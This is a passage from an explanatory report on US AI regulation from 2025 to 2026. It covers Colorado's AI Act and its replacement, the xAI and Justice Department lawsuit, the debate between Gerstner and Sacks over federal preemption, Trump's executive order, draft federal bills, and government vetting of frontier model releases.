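Others agreed with Gerstner that the act was unworkable, including some who held no shares in AI companies. Colorado's own leaders also had doubts. Polis called a special session of the legislature in August 2025 after expressing concern that the act would impose high costs on businesses and on state and local government. Legislators could not agree on amendments and delayed the act instead, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in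 Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who was responsible for enforcing the act, as "already skeptical" of it.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Weiser in federal court to block the act. According to lawyers at Jenner & Block, xAI argued that the act violated free speech and equal protection, was unconstitutionally vague and burdened interstate commerce. The last two arguments resemble Gerstner's objections.

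The federal government joined the suit on 24 April, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's executive order against such laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Its argument differed from Gerstner's. The Justice Department (2026) said the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The act did exempt systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The suit relied on the Constitution and not on a federal AI law, so it was not a case of federal preemption. David Sacks makes a related complaint about ideology in AI models.

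Colorado agreed to hold off enforcing the act, which had not yet taken effect. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The order bars Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement for the act that legislators passed in the same session. The judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

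Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that it had broad support from both parties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The old law is not repealed until that date either, so its duties seem to have taken legal effect on 30 June 2026. They had no practical effect because Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce them that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

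Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that the new law drops the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments. It keeps notices, explanations and the right to correct data, and requires human review of adverse decisions where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks a fix is possible.

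The replacement largely addresses Gerstner's worry about frontier models. A developer must provide documents only if it marketed, configured or contracted its system for consequential decisions, and a company that supplies a component without knowing it is part of such a system is not a developer. But the new law also states that developers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for uses they intended or contracted for. A rejected applicant may therefore have clearer grounds for suing a developer than under the act Gerstner criticised, although the new law creates no new right to sue.

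The delivery firm in Denver gains less from the change than a large employer does. The change removed both the exemption for small deployers and the duties it covered. The firm no longer has to report discrimination to the attorney general, but it must keep records for three years. The startup that sells the software gains much more, because a developer's duties are now far lighter.

Colorado's retreat supports Gerstner's view that the original act required too much and was hard to follow. It also wasted some effort, since Proskauer's lawyers had advised employers in the spring to prepare as though the act would take effect on 30 June. But the state replaced the law before enforcing it against anyone, without a moratorium or an act of Congress. The federal lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but they also faced the June deadline, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law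 as the result of several years of negotiation.

Businesses are still unhappy. On 26 October, Crenshaw (2026) set out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He called parts of the draft rules "operationally infeasible" and complained that Colorado had not estimated what they would cost. The attorney general's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise was not binding. At the same hearing, consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

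The court order may give companies more protection than the promise. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request an injunction, and the docket showed no request by mid-November. Unless the court rules first, the order as worded would prevent the attorney general from acting on violations in the new law's first weeks.

California's own rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but with "vastly different thresholds" from Colorado's, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. A large employer that hires in both states will have to work through two sets of definitions, a fair example of the patchwork Gerstner complained about. The Denver firm may be exempt from California's rules even if it hires there, because they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. Colorado passed its own chatbot law in 2026, so the companion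 chatbot company will have to follow two sets of safety rules if it has users in both states.

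## David Sacks, the AI Action Plan and federal policy since 2025

Gerstner and the Trump administration both wanted one federal framework to override state AI laws. In 2025 Gerstner asked for more than the administration proposed in its plan, and he gave different reasons from David Sacks, who argued for preemption from inside the White House.

### What the AI Action Plan says about state laws

The administration released the AI Action Plan, its main AI policy document, on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium. MeriTalk reports that the plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. Its main recommendation on the states, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025), is to keep AI-related federal money away from those with "burdensome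 AI regulations that waste these funds". But the plan also says the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

The White House budget office was to carry this out with the agencies that run discretionary AI programmes, in which officials choose who gets the money. The plan does not define "burdensome" or "AI-related", according to CFO Dive, and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that a "whole slew of funding" could be at risk. State governments could not tell which laws would cost them money, an uncertainty similar to the one Gerstner said companies face under vague state laws.

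StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump's AI Action Plan* treats the plan as a revival of the moratorium. That is fair if the moratorium means Ted Cruz's final version, which also worked through federal money. The House version would have made state AI laws unenforceable, which the plan does not do. Withholding federal money helps companies only if the state gives in. If Colorado had lost a research grant over its AI Act, a startup in Denver would still have had to comply with the act, and the local university might have been short of money.

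Gerstner's moratorium would have suspended all state AI laws, prudent or not. He made no known public comment on this part of the plan.

### The All-In episode of 7 November 2025

A week after his conversation with Altman and Nadella, Gerstner appeared on the All-In episode *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?*. The hosts turned to state laws because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, partly due to state-by-state regulation in America.

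Sacks and his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor, made nearly all the arguments for preemption. Palihapitiya said American companies were competing at a disadvantage while Chinese open models kept improving. He compared state AI laws to California's vehicle emission standards, which he said had forced carmakers to build one set of cars for California and another for everyone else. Another host replied that the standards had also got rid of smog.

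The car example supports Palihapitiya's argument less than he suggested. Congress bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but lets California seek permission to set stricter ones, which other states may copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards. This arrangement is a precedent for federal preemption, but also for letting one state try stricter rules.

Sacks's main argument for federal preemption was ideological. He said Democratic states wanted to put diversity policies into AI models by banning algorithmic discrimination, which he took to mean a model saying "something bad about a protected group". He argued that because those states had the most market power, companies would build their models to suit them, and people in Texas and Florida would get the same models. He called this "ideological capture" and said only federal preemption could stop it.

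Colorado's 2024 act does not fit that description well, because it dealt with decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters. An offensive answer from a chatbot would not by itself have violated it. A narrower version of Sacks's worry is reasonable. A company that sells hiring software might adjust its scores to avoid unequal results between groups, then sell the adjusted version everywhere. People disagree about whether that would be ideological capture or fairer hiring, and a federal law would have to settle that question too.

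Sacks also said that a quarter of state AI bills came from California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. Those four states have a little under a quarter of the country's people, so their share of the bills is roughly in line with their population. His point about their market power doesn't depend on that figure.

Gerstner said AI was becoming "deeply unpopular in America" because "doomers" were frightening people about jobs and because people blamed AI for higher electricity bills. He said Republican senators and House members had told him they were afraid even to mention AI. He called both beliefs "false narratives" and said that slowing down would be an "own goal", since China would not.

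He did not mention ideology or the Constitution, and he did not argue in that passage that the beliefs were false. Sacks had said earlier in the episode that the way to ease fears about electricity prices was to let AI companies build their own power supply.

His explanation is still better than the one he gave on 31 October, when he blamed the moratorium's defeat on doomerism and ignorance in Washington. If voters dislike AI, legislators of both parties have an ordinary reason to regulate it, but preemption is also harder to defend because Congress would be overriding laws that many voters want. Gerstner treated public opinion as something the industry had to change through persuasion.

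### Where Gerstner and Sacks differ

Sacks and Gerstner agreed most closely about paperwork. Sacks asked why a developer should report safety incidents to fifty states, each with its own agency, definition and deadline. This is a more specific version of Gerstner's complaint about compliance. It is also the best argument Sacks made in the episode, because a single federal form would solve the problem without requiring agreement on what counts as bias. Sacks said little about startups without lawyers, a particular concern of Gerstner's.

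Sacks favored narrower preemption than Gerstner. He said there were "definitely areas where you don't preempt", while Gerstner had asked in October for a moratorium on all state AI laws.

Sacks also made an openly partisan argument for preemption. He wanted to use the Republican majority to "let Donald Trump write these rules" instead of governors such as Gavin Newsom. That argument works only while one's own party is in charge. Gerstner's reasons would apply equally under a Democratic president, because a startup's legal costs don't depend on who signed the law.

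Sacks based his legal argument on the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. Gerstner made a similar point when he called AI "inherently interstate", though he did not present it as a legal argument. The clause gives Congress ample power to pass a national AI law, but it is a much weaker basis for striking down state laws when Congress has not acted. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

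Gerstner clearly saw Sacks as an ally. On 31 October he told Altman and Nadella that he hoped Sacks and the president would use trade policy against restrictive European rules. He was objecting to what those rules require, not to a patchwork, because the European Union's AI Act is a single law for 27 countries. He would presumably dislike an American federal law with the same requirements, even though it would give the industry one set of rules.

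### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans in Congress tried again in late 2025 to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It required the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of those laws. States with laws on that list could lose leftover money from the federal broadband programme, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.

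The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires a model to alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

The executive order did not displace any state law on the day Trump signed it. An executive order tells federal officials what to do, but they can override state law only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives them the power. A regulator has to find that power in laws that Congress mostly wrote before modern AI existed, and the task force has to persuade judges that a state law is invalid. Until one of them succeeds, companies must keep following the state law. CSIS's *Trump Signs EO Targeting State AI Laws* predicted that the order would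 face legal and political challenges.

The order clearly reflects Sacks's influence. In it, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and claimed the ban might force models to produce false results. The task force's lawyers are also targeting the ban, and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado the following April.

The order's exceptions for state laws on child safety, most data centre matters and a state government's own use of AI apply only to the national law that Trump told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, to draft, so they do not stop the task force from suing. But they mean that the administration was prepared to leave in place at least the parts of California's SB 243, one of the two laws Gerstner had attacked by name, that protect minors.

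The order divided the right. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus discussed a split between "Silicon Valley Republicans and MAGA populists". They also discussed the administration's decision to let Nvidia export its H200 chips to China. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, that federal decision may well matter more than a state's reporting deadline.

### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

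By April 2026 the White House had published its recommendation to Congress. A speaker on a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast (2026) described it as a three-page document with seven sections that combined "very broad preemption of state AI laws" with very little federal policy. It would have no legal force unless Congress passed it. Gerstner had said in October that nobody was asking for "no regulation", but the framework came fairly close to recommending no new regulation of AI companies.

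Sacks had given up the title of AI czar by then. On 8 June, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his warning that America led China by only six to nine months and could lose that lead if Washington overregulated. He kept at least some of his influence, since in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him Trump's top adviser on AI. He told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

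On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more substantial proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), the draft ran to 269 pages, and they wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before formally introducing it.

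The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Unlike Gerstner's moratorium, it has an end date and comes with federal rules. A safety group complained that those rules would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

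The draft might also have disappointed Gerstner because it would leave startups subject to many state rules. A ban on state laws about AI development would probably displace California's SB 53, which governs how the largest developers manage risk. It would probably leave in place most of Colorado's rules for employers and landlords, as well as California's rules for companion chatbots. Companies that train frontier models would benefit, but a startup selling hiring software would still have to comply with several state laws.

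In July, House members introduced a separate bipartisan bill drawn from the draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). California's legislators had left audits out of SB 53, so a national law could be stricter in this respect than the state law it replaced.

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that House and Senate members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Congress then left Washington until after the November elections without acting on any general framework. By early December, it still had not passed a law preempting state AI regulation.

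### Federal control of frontier models

While Congress debated, the administration began to control the release of frontier models itself. In May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed reports in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* that the White House planned to vet these models before their public release. They attributed the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had altered the administration's view of AI risk. Ball had been an AI adviser in Trump's White House.

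Lawfare's October 2026 article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that Trump signed an order in June calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

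Federal intervention can be more disruptive than state regulation. SB 53 allows California to seek at most $1 million per violation, and Colorado never enforced its 2024 act against anyone. The federal government, however, took a leading company's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. A startup that had built its service on one of them would have had to switch to another model at once, whatever its own state's laws said. Altimeter had helped lead Anthropic's funding round two weeks before.

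Federal control did not bring the certainty Gerstner wanted either. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish frontier companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers free expression. Such a power is harder to plan around than a badly written state statute, which a company can at least read and argue about in court.

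Gerstner could fairly reply that the executive branch took these actions, while he had asked for legislation. A statute could say when the government may hold back a model, for how long and with what right of appeal. The events of June are a good argument for such a law. But they weaken the case for suspending state laws in the meantime, because the federal controls did not replace any state duties and Anthropic had to deal with both.

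Pre-release security checks are also the kind of rule that many defenders of state regulation would leave to Washington, so this episode is little help in deciding who should regulate landlords or companion chatbots. Gerstner has made no known public statement about the episode, the December order, the White House framework or the Great American AI Act.

### The states and the November elections

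States continued to pass AI laws despite the December order. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, all with Republican governors, were among those that did so in the first half of 2026. That fits Gerstner's remark about Republicans and public opinion better than Sacks's description of Democratic states imposing their views on everyone else.

State action on AI sped up in September. In *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, Sloan (2026) reports that governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued executive orders or took other steps within a month. The Republican governors of Utah and Texas cracked down on data centre development. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and signed a voluntary accord with technology executives. Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, dismissed Trump's White House meeting with the executives as a "billionaire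 boys club" and said governors "cannot just sit on our hands".

Moore, who chairs the National Governors Association, recruited its Republican co-chair, Mike Braun of Indiana, to help write a common position. It appeared in the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) on 22 November, from a bipartisan group called the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Stanciuc reports that the governors asked for a federal framework for national risks but wanted to keep protecting consumers, workers and children themselves. Under this division, Gerstner would get a national rule for frontier models, but states could still pass laws like the two he criticised in October 2025.

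After the midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork to survive, though they think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Trump can still veto bills, so any law would need support from both parties or enough votes to override him. Sacks wanted preemption while Republicans held Congress, and that chance is nearly gone. Gerstner has asked for a single national law, but the new Congress may want more regulation than he does.
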